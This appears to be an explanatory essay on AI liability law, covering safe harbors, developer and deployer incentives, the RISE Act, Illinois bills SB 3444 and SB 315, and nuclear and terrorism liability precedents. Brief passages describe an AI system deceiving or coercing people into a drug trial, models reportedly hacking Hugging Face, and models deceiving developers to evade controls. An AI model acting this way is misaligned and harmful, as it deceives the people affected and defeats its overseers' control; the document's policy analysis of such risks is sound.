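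Firms may also report only violations that do them little damage. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies disclosed to the EPA were typically minor compared with the ones the agency found itself. Many reports from AI developers about late paperwork would be weak evidence that the developers were looking for dangerous behavior.

Even so, the EPA's policy is a better model than the Texas clause. Under the EPA's policy, companies have to tell the agency what they found, correct it, and give up what they gained in the meantime, while Texas can excuse a firm completely without learning anything from it.

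### Choosing conditions for a safe harbor

Legislators who want to keep a safe harbor but limit the damage it does can attach conditions to it. Each condition below addresses a different weakness, but firms can work around every condition.

| Condition | What it is meant to stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Protection that outlives the test behind it | The firm renews against the same old test |
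| Duty to disclose flaws | Firms keeping dangers to themselves | The firm avoids looking for flaws |
| Revocation | Firms relaxing once they have a certificate | Harm occurs before anyone acts |
| Exception for known dangers | Firms ignoring flaws they have found | The firm avoids learning about flaws |

A fixed expiry date is easy to write but suits AI poorly, because a developer might change a model substantially a month after earning a one-year certificate. Colorado's original act required a new assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, so a changed system could still have gone up to three months without a current assessment. Protection could instead end as soon as the system changes, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audit certificates. Developers might then put off small safety fixes to avoid paying for a new certificate, so the rule would need to exempt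 changes that only tighten safeguards.

An exception for known dangers has a more serious problem, which is that it can discourage developers from looking for dangers. In the earlier example of an odd test result, a $200,000 investigation had a one-in-five chance of finding a $3 million flaw that would cost $500,000 to fix. A developer liable only for dangers it knows about would fix the flaw if it found it, so investigating would cost $300,000 on average, including repairs. Not investigating would cost the developer nothing, so it doesn't investigate.

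Half protection does slightly better here. A developer that would otherwise have paid for all the harm now expects to pay for half. Investigating then saves it $200,000 on average after the cost of repairs, which is exactly what the investigation costs. With somewhat weaker protection, investigating would save the developer more than it costs.

A legislature could also extend the exception to dangers that a reasonable search would have revealed. That brings back case-by-case review and some of its uncertainty, but only about whether the developer searched properly. A duty to disclose flaws also needs to cover those that a reasonable search would have revealed, and it works better if disclosure lowers the penalty, as it does under the EPA's policy.

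Revocation is the weakest of the four on its own, because someone has to notice a problem and act before the accident. The Federal Trade Commission went twenty years before it first removed a children's privacy program. Utah's approach avoids this delay by protecting a firm only if it was complying when the alleged violation occurred, so no official has to withdraw the protection. If a legislature put that condition into a defense against injury claims, the injured person's lawyers would do much of the checking.

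## How is safety effort divided between developers and deployers?

Most harm from AI depends on how careful at least two parties are. With a diagnostic model, for example, the developer decides how thoroughly to test it, the hospital decides which patients to use it on, and the hospital's doctors decide how closely to check the results. A law that protects one of them from lawsuits can change how careful all of them are.

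### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed that courts apply this idea by asking which party was better placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The court does not have to make the comparison itself, as Learned Hand did. This is an advantage in AI cases because courts rarely have the figures.

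Suppose a developer could fix a flaw in a diagnostic model for $300,000, while each of the 200 hospitals that use the model could guard against it for $20,000 a year, or $4 million a year in total. The developer is then the cheapest cost avoider. But if the flaw appears only because one hospital connected the model to an old scanner, the cheapest cost avoider is that hospital.

People disagree about whether the developer or the deployer is the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a securities firm with its own compliance team can prevent breaches of securities law more easily than the developer of a general AI model. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the doctor or loan officer who makes the final decision often only appears to be the cheapest cost avoider, because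 they don't control the training data or the model's design. Segal would hold liable whoever can best observe and control the risk across all users. The two arguments apply to different kinds of error. A broker knows which rules apply to its business, but a doctor who sees one patient at a time may never notice that a model fails for one patient in 500.

Calabresi's principle is harder to apply when both parties should take care. Suppose a model's errors would do $10 million of harm a year if nobody took precautions. Testing would cost the developer $1 million and remove half the errors. Checking would cost doctors $2 million in time and catch 70 percent of whatever errors remained. The table shows the combined yearly cost of care and harm, in millions of dollars, if doctors cannot tell whether the developer tested. The last column assumes the errors are so hard to spot that checking catches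 only 10 percent.

| Who is liable | Checking catches 70 percent | Checking catches 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, for all harm | 5 | 10 |
| The developer, for all harm | 6 | 6 |
| Each of them, if careless | 4.5 | 6 |
| Nobody | 10 | 10 |

If only doctors are liable for an AI tool's errors, the developer skips testing, and doctors check the tool's output when checking is worth the effort. Doctors stop checking if liability falls only on the developer, which then tests the tool. Protecting one party from liability can therefore make the other more careful, as happened with pilots after aircraft makers became immune from liability. But if doctors cannot catch the errors, protecting the developer only leads it to skip testing.

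Protecting one party can also make the other less careful. Doctors may need something from the developer to check an answer, such as a record of the sources the model used. If a developer with immunity stops providing that record, checking may catch 10 percent of errors instead of 70, and doctors will no longer find it worth their time.

A similar problem explains why Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules that apply only to deployers can backfire. Suppose that without any rule, a developer brings a product to 3 on a safety scale and the deployer raises it to 5. The law then requires deployers to reach 4. The developer can now contribute almost nothing, because the deployer has to reach 4 anyway, and the product ends up less safe than before.

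### What customers can see

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who relies on an AI system that sometimes invents facts. If only the expert is liable, the developer spends nothing on extra accuracy, because buyers cannot see that spending and so will not pay for it. If only the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but experts may check too little. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable is worthwhile only where the expert's checking is critical. The case for holding the developer liable grows stronger as AI becomes more accurate.

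They also found that better checking can make the AI less accurate. Let q be the chance that a risky decision, such as surgery, would do harm H. When the developer is liable and the expert does not check, each unit of accuracy saves the developer qH/2. If the expert checks and catches a share m of the invented answers, each unit saves only (1 − m)qH/2. If H is $1 million, q is one half and m is 60 percent, one more percentage point of accuracy saves the developer $2,500 per decision without checking and $1,000 with it.

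In Tsoy's model, the provider invests in safety even without liability because its customers know how much it has invested. A law that protects developers from liability therefore reduces their safety effort less if it also lets customers see how safe the product is.

### The RISE Act

The *RISE Act of 2025*, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in the US Senate that June, would give developers immunity from civil liability in exchange for disclosure. The immunity would cover their products' errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. The professional would remain liable under existing malpractice law. In her announcement, Lummis said that professionals would keep the duty to verify an AI system's outputs and that the bill does not create "blanket immunity". The bill is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *S.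 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before release and keep them up to date. The model card describes the training data, the tests and their results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and types of failure, and of suitable uses.

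None of these conditions requires the product to be safe, so a developer that published poor test results would still be immune. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a cursory card would be enough if every developer published cursory cards. Hand rejected that kind of defense in the case of the tugs without radios.

The immunity does not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It also does not apply when a patient consults a chatbot without a professional. Like Dean Ball's plan, the bill mainly removes liability for ordinary carelessness.

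A developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material type of failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. The duty to update after discovering a failure, like any duty to disclose known flaws, gives a developer no reason to look for them. A known fault can also affect patients during the 30 days. If doctors consult a model 50,000 times a day and a newly discovered fault affects one consultation in 10,000, about 150 patients could get a faulty answer before the deadline.

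Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, advised Lummis's office on the bill and tentatively endorsed it, according to VentureBeat (2025). He worried about the 30-day delay, excessive redaction, and developers choosing to accept liability and keep their specifications secret. Opting out in this way is less of a problem for safety spending, because the developer can still be sued. But a developer with few assets could keep its specifications secret and have little reason to be careful.

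In the example above, the bill's disclosures could lead the developer to test its model. If checking works and doctors pay for all the harm, buying a tested model saves them $1.5 million a year in damages. They would pay up to that much extra for it, which would make the $1 million of tests worthwhile for the developer. De Chiara and colleagues cite a similar, earlier result by Hay and Spier that making only users liable can work well if they can pay for the harm and can see what the manufacturer has invested.

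Malpractice law makes doctors pay only for harm they cause through carelessness. A doctor who checks a model's output as closely as the profession expects owes nothing for the errors that get through, so buying a better-tested model would not reduce what the doctor owes. If the developer is also immune, the patient bears the loss. Doctors would have a legal reason to choose safer models only if courts treated choosing a poorly documented one as careless.

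### Can a doctor act on a model card?

A model card is most useful to whoever buys the software. If the card shows that the developer trained the model only on adults, a hospital can keep it out of the children's ward. The card is less useful to a doctor making a decision about a particular patient. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, a doctor who reads 40 of its answers a day can expect two to be wrong but can't tell from the card which two they are.

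Doctors can catch some errors from their own knowledge. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, describe a study in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the blood-pressure drug verapamil. They write that any prescriber would recognize the danger. A fluent answer supported by invented evidence is harder to catch, and *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that the developer is better placed than the doctor to detect it. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* cites growing research showing that doctors are poorly prepared to make sure AI works safely for the patient they are treating.

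Lawyers are often in a better position than some other professionals to check an AI's output. They can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. The RISE Act treats all the learned professions alike, although leaving liability with the professional makes more sense where checking is quick and reliable.

US regulators have tried something like model cards in medicine. A rule finalized in late 2023 required developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive AI tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label. In January 2026, the federal health technology office proposed removing the requirement, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The office also wanted to reduce the burden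 on developers, and its proposal does not prove that the disclosures are useless. But the RISE Act would grant immunity in return for much the same kind of document.

### The precedent of drug warnings

The law already relies on doctors to pass on drug warnings. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker must warn the doctor about a drug's risks, and the doctor decides what to tell the patient. Every state has adopted some version of this doctrine, according to a court decision quoted on the Drug & Device Law Blog.

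The RISE Act would protect developers much more than the learned intermediary doctrine protects drug makers. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, the California Supreme Court explained that the doctrine "does not create an immunity" from the maker's general duty of care (Groban, 2024). It determines whom the maker must warn, and a patient can still sue if the warning to the doctor was inadequate. In California, a maker can also be strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk it did not know about, if the best available science could have revealed it. Under the RISE Act, developers would have to disclose only the limitations they know about, and the Act would block claims about careless design and testing as well as inadequate warnings.

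The *Himes* case also shows how a warning can fail to reach the patient. Michelle Himes sued the maker of an electroconvulsive therapy device, alleging that it had not warned her doctor of permanent memory loss and brain damage. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway. The court held that she could still prove causation by showing that he would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. The company's lawyer told the court that the doctor had never read any of the material the company sent him.

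Under the RISE Act, a model card would protect the developer equally well whether or not doctors read it. A patient harmed after the developer missed an update would face a problem like Himes's, because it is hard to prove that the missing update caused the harm if the doctor never read updates.

Doctors may also lose the freedom to refuse a poorly documented product. Etkin and Joralemon note that, as AI tools improve, malpractice law may come to require doctors to consult them. Doctors could then be sued for ignoring a tool or for relying on it.

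### A shield for everyone

The first version of California's SB 813 made the opposite mistake by protecting deployers as well as developers from liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer, because the bill's only exception was for intentional misconduct.

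Suppose keeping the fleet off the road until the software is fixed would cost $2 million and prevent $6 million in expected harm. The company would stop the vehicles under ordinary negligence law, but under the bill it would save $2 million by letting them run.

The committee also warned that deployers would be safer in court if they never examined a certified system. This affects the developer's safety effort too, because a fleet operator often sees faults on real roads before the developer does. If the operator stops looking, the developer loses its best source of reports.

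### Moving liability by contract

Developers and deployers can shift the cost of failures between themselves by contract, whatever the law provides. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the developer to investing more, because the developer will have to pay for failures. Customers who cannot judge a model's quality can still see whether its developer is willing to cover their losses.

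If the developer promises to pay in full (an indemnity), the deployer has less reason to check, just as when only the developer is liable. The contract can limit this problem by covering only customers that keep the safety filters on and review the output. De Chiara and colleagues analyze a similar legal rule, under which the developer pays only if the expert checked. They caution that a court would need to be able to verify the checking.

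Contracts work less well when one side writes all the terms. A large developer can require a small clinic to cover the developer's losses, even for flaws the clinic could not have found. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that such contracts divide the loss between developer and deployer but do nothing for the person harmed. An indemnity is also worth little if the company that gave it cannot pay.

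The RISE Act might interfere with these bargains. When a developer is immune, the act would override "any claim arising under State law" over an error, and contract claims generally arise under state law. Read literally, it could stop a hospital from enforcing a developer's promise to pay, though a court might read it more narrowly.

### When a deployer becomes a developer

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role, and a deployer can take on the developer's role. Under Article 25, a company becomes the "provider", the Act's term for a developer, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also becomes the provider if it gives a system that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose, such as using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance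 or changes its purpose.

Treating the company that changed a system as its new provider follows Calabresi's principle, since that company usually knows most about the change. The original developer must still supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs, unless the developer had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. When several firms are liable for the same damage under the new Product Liability Directive, the injured person can recover from any of them, so a dispute over which firm caused the fault need not delay payment.

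The rule may also discourage useful changes. Suppose a hospital could spend $40,000 to retrain a model on its own patients and prevent $100,000 of harm. If retraining made the hospital a provider and the new duties cost $150,000, it would not retrain the model. A legislature could reduce this problem by exempting modifications that the developer has approved in advance.

The RISE Act's definition of a developer includes anyone who modifies an AI product, so a hospital that customized a model might gain immunity by publishing the required documents. In Europe, customizing the model could instead give the hospital more duties.

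### Certificates that small deployers cannot check

Small deployers have a strong case for relying on a certificate. A clinic with two doctors cannot repeat a developer's tests. If 1,000 clinics each spent $200,000 testing the same model, they would spend $200 million on findings they could all get from one good outside examination. Laufer and colleagues also warn that putting every safety duty on those who adapt a model burdens the "little guy".

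Much of this argument already holds under ordinary negligence law. A clinic is not careless to skip $200,000 of testing that would prevent only $5,000 of expected harm there. It could still face the cost of proving this in court, which a presumption of due care for deployers that use a certified system as intended would help reduce.

A certificate should not excuse the clinic from checks that only it can make, such as whether its patients resemble those in the tests. It also should not cover faults that the clinic noticed, or would have noticed with ordinary attention. With those two limits, the presumption would help the clinic but not the fleet operator in the committee's example.

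Protecting small deployers weakens one of the pressures on developers to make safer products, because a clinic that can rely on any certified product has less reason to pay extra for the safest one. The developer would therefore also need to remain liable.

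## Does the comparison change when the harm could be catastrophic?

Keeping developers liable does less for safety when the possible harm exceeds everything they could pay. Suppose a frontier model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that does $100 billion of harm, for example by helping someone release an engineered virus. The developer and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion. A $150 million precaution would halve the risk and so prevent $500 million of expected harm. But it would save the developer only $100 million in expected damages, so a developer that cares only about profit would skip it.

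Courts would also have little to guide them. Learned Hand could compare the *Anna C* with earlier barge cases, but no court has yet judged a catastrophe caused by AI, and nobody can measure the probability used in Hand's formula. If experts' estimates of the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the expected harm ranges from $1 billion to $10 million. A $100 million precaution that removed the danger would be worth its cost at the higher estimate but not at the lower one. A jury would choose between the estimates after the catastrophe, when the higher one would look obvious. Uncertainty is seldom larger than this, and Kolstad and colleagues found that large enough uncertainty leads firms to take too little care.

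A well-chosen safe harbor could do better than liability here by getting the developer to take a precaution that liability alone did not produce. The developer expects to pay $200 million in damages if it skips the precaution, so it would spend $150 million on it in return for immunity. However, victims of any catastrophe that still happened would lose their claim to the $20 billion.

A badly chosen safe harbor could do far more damage when the potential harm is catastrophic. If the required step turned out to be useless, developers would no longer have a legal reason to take even the cheaper precautions that liability would otherwise encourage. Every developer that relied on the harbor would make the same mistake at the same time. The SEC had two decades of share trades to study before it fixed its defense for executives, but legislators might not learn that an AI harbor was too weak until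 a catastrophe happened.

### Illinois considers immunity for the largest harms

In February 2026, State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to have caused or enabled the harm, either through somebody making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

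The bill would not have protected a developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Any other developer would have needed only to publish a safety protocol and a report on its test results, and to follow the protocol until it released the model. The protocol had to contain a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and safeguards, but the bill did not set a level of safety for any of them or require anyone outside the company to check.

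Dean Ball had suggested full protection only for harms below a threshold, but SB 3444 did the reverse. Under the bill, a developer could have been immune if its model caused 100 deaths but would have faced ordinary lawsuits if it caused 99.

Developers with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by letting a US agency test their models. OpenAI (2026) describes itself as the first US company to sign the EU's code of practice and among the first to make a voluntary agreement with the federal testing center. It may therefore have met the conditions already. If so, the state would have given up its residents' claims without getting any extra safety.

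The developer in the example would have saved $200 million in expected damages by publishing two documents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Fortune that this was "a very weak requirement" in exchange for "near total protection" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The exception for recklessness would have kept some pressure on developers to address grave dangers they knew about but, like other exceptions for known dangers, it would also have given them a reason not to look for others.

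### OpenAI changes its position

SB 3444 was an OpenAI initiative, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026), an account of the April 9 hearing. A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic publicly opposed the bill the following week. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

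By mid-May OpenAI had backed away from the safe harbor. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, reprints a report by the publication Transformer that quotes written testimony to the state senate from OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer: "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward common national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

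The text of SB 3444 makes that distinction hard to accept. The bill would have required almost nothing beyond the conditions for its safe harbor. Developers would have had to publish safety documents only to qualify for immunity, so a developer that published none would have remained open to lawsuits but broken no rule.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315. The Senate passed it on May 21 and the legislature adopted it on May 29 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). On May 22, the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, the last action listed on the bill's page (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois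 Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### What Illinois enacted instead

| | SB 3444 (not passed) | SB 315 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | A condition for immunity | A duty from January 2028 |
| Outside check | None required | An independent audit every year |
| Injury claims over a catastrophe | Blocked unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | Unchanged |
| Ignoring the plan | Loss of immunity, if it happened before release | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

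The duties to publish a plan and hire an auditor apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents, bars its pay from depending on what it finds, and prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

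Only the attorney general can sue for violations of SB 315, but the act preserves everyone's rights and remedies under other law. A victim's family could still sue for negligence and might use a critical audit report as evidence. The act does not specify how much weight a favorable report should get, so the usual rule that compliance is evidence of care would presumably apply.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". A developer can therefore make the audits easier to pass by promising less. The fines are also small next to the cost of serious precautions. If the developer's plan included the $150 million precaution, skipping it would save $149 million even after paying the largest fine for a first violation. The lawsuits that SB 315 preserved are a much stronger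 threat, since skipping the precaution adds $100 million to the developer's expected damages.

### A cap on liability for nuclear accidents

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Electric companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy the available insurance, promised government money on top of it, and capped total liability for an accident.

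The industry has since taken over most of the government's share. An operator must now carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress decides whether to pay for the rest. After a serious accident, operators also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

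*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm itself. An uncapped rule has the same weakness. Japanese law set no limit on what Tokyo Electric owed after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, but compensation passed ¥10 trillion and the company could pay only with the state's help. Unlimited liability had not made the industry careful either. According to research the paper cites, Japan's system of nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

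It is hard to tell how the Price-Anderson Act has affected how careful reactor owners are, because US reactors also need a federal license and undergo constant inspection. An owner contributes the same amount to the pool whether the accident happens at its own reactor or somebody else's, so the pool gives owners a reason to worry about one another's safety but little extra reason to worry about their own. The damage an accident would do to their own reactor gives them a stronger reason to be careful. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

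That same year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. Safety improved over the following decades, but federal regulators had become stricter too.

AI developers would find this arrangement harder to copy. If six developers took part, each would have to promise about $2.7 billion to match the nuclear total. Most utilities served separate territories, so they could let other utilities' engineers look around, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A developer also might not lose its model in an accident the way a utility loses its reactor.

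Kierans and colleagues nevertheless see a cap as a way to persuade developers to adopt strict safety standards, with a federal body to certify them. The standards would have to make up for the developer's weaker incentive to take precautions under a cap. If a cap cut the developer's maximum payment from $20 billion to $10 billion, the precaution in the example would save it $50 million in expected damages instead of $100 million.

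### Certified products against terrorism

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is closer to the original idea of immunity for certified AI. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies feared lawsuits if their security products failed to stop another attack. The act lets them apply to the Department of Homeland Security for two levels of legal protection.

The first level, designation, caps a seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry and rules out punitive damages. The second, certification, requires a further review of whether the product is safe and performs as intended. Certification adds a presumption that defeats injury claims unless the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when submitting information to the department. Both levels apply only to claims arising from an act that the secretary of homeland security has determined to be terrorism.

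Companies therefore have to submit their products for expert review before they get any protection, which SB 3444 did not require. But the presumption depends on how honestly the seller dealt with the department, so a seller that carelessly overlooked a flaw could keep the presumption.

There is no good evidence on whether the act has made security products better or worse, and courts have hardly tested it. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM Resorts argued that the act protected it because its security contractor had been certified. MGM settled with the victims for up to $800 million before any court ruled on that argument.

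The SAFETY Act also covers a different kind of product from frontier models. An airport scanner reduces a danger that other people create, so protecting its maker can improve safety if more airports then buy scanners, whereas a frontier model can itself add to the danger. The act is therefore a better precedent for defensive AI tools, such as software that checks synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, than for the general models whose misuse those tools are meant to catch.

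### Charging developers for near misses

Weil wants to increase developers' liability rather than cap it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and releasing the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and hold developers strictly liable. He also proposes compulsory insurance and punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse.

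Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and, unable to find enough volunteers honestly, deceives or coerces people into taking part. The developer could afford to compensate them. But a system that would do this might have done something far worse in another setting, and no court could collect damages for a catastrophe if the developer could not pay them. Weil would therefore have courts collect part of those damages after the smaller accident.

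Suppose a flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.1 percent chance of causing the $100 billion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $100 million of expected harm, of which the developer would expect to pay only $20 million. To make up the missing $80 million, a court would have to award $800 million in punitive damages for the smaller accident.

This is 80 times the victims' actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, which would close only about a ninth of the gap. Weil would also award punitive damages without malicious or reckless conduct, which courts usually require. A legislature might close more of the gap with a fine, which would face different constitutional limits.

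Under Weil's proposal, a court would also have to estimate how close the accident came to a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Ordinary damages for such a break-in would cover the platform's losses. Weil's proposal would also require the court to consider what else models capable of the break-in might have done, and experts would disagree widely about that.

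Punishing near misses also gives developers a reason to hide them, and SB 315 would only partly prevent this. A developer would have to report within 72 hours if a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It would not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless somebody is hurt. The reports would also be exempt from the state's public-records law, so an injured person's lawyers could not simply request them.

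### A model bill for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a model bill in July 2026 that legislators can adapt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes that frontier developers be strictly liable if their models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do at least $1 billion of property damage. These totals could come from one event or build up over 12 months, so a flaw that led to two deaths a week could make a developer liable.

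Under the bill, victims could sue without proving carelessness or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Deployers would be exempt from this new liability but still subject to existing negligence law. The bill would also void contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's losses, which would protect small clinics that now have to accept such terms.

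For five years, developers that publish their model weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes, even if someone else had modified the model. They cannot recall or monitor the copies, so some would probably stop publishing weights. This would limit one route to misuse, but it would also leave fewer models for the researchers and small companies that use them safely.

Critics of strict liability worry more broadly about losing useful products. Suppose a model would earn its developer $500 million and provide $2 billion in benefits to other people, but carries the $1 billion of expected harm from the first example. Releasing it would do more good than harm, yet a developer that had to pay the full $1 billion, for instance through compulsory insurance, would hold it back. Supporters can reply that a government could openly subsidize such a model, which would be better than making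 the victims of a catastrophe bear the losses.

Without compulsory insurance, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million, so it would release the model. The institute warns of harm on a scale that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", but it does not mention an insurance requirement in its summary of the bill. The bill would therefore do less to discourage innovation than critics fear and less to improve safety than the institute hopes.

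Weil's plan includes compulsory insurance, but insurers are starting to exclude AI from ordinary policies. If none would cover a frontier model, the requirement would amount to a ban. That might be the right result if insurers had judged the model too dangerous, but they might also refuse just because they had no past losses to base a price on.

Strict liability also has a weakness, identified by Shavell, in that firms unable to pay for the harm take less care than they would under a clear negligence standard. The developer would skip the $150 million precaution under strict liability, but would take it if courts clearly required it, to avoid $200 million in expected damages.

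The institute answers that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. If victims could prove it only half the time, skipping the precaution would cost a developer just $100 million under the negligence rule, so the developer would skip it under that rule too. Audits that made carelessness easier to prove would therefore strengthen the case for keeping the negligence rule.

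OpenAI would rather rely on government testing. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, favors "preventing harm before it occurs, rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward" (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). A government can require precautions and also hold developers liable for harm. If a regulator made the $150 million precaution compulsory and could enforce it, the developer would have to take it under any liability rule. A strictly liable developer would also have a reason to halve the remaining risk if it could do so for less than $50 million.
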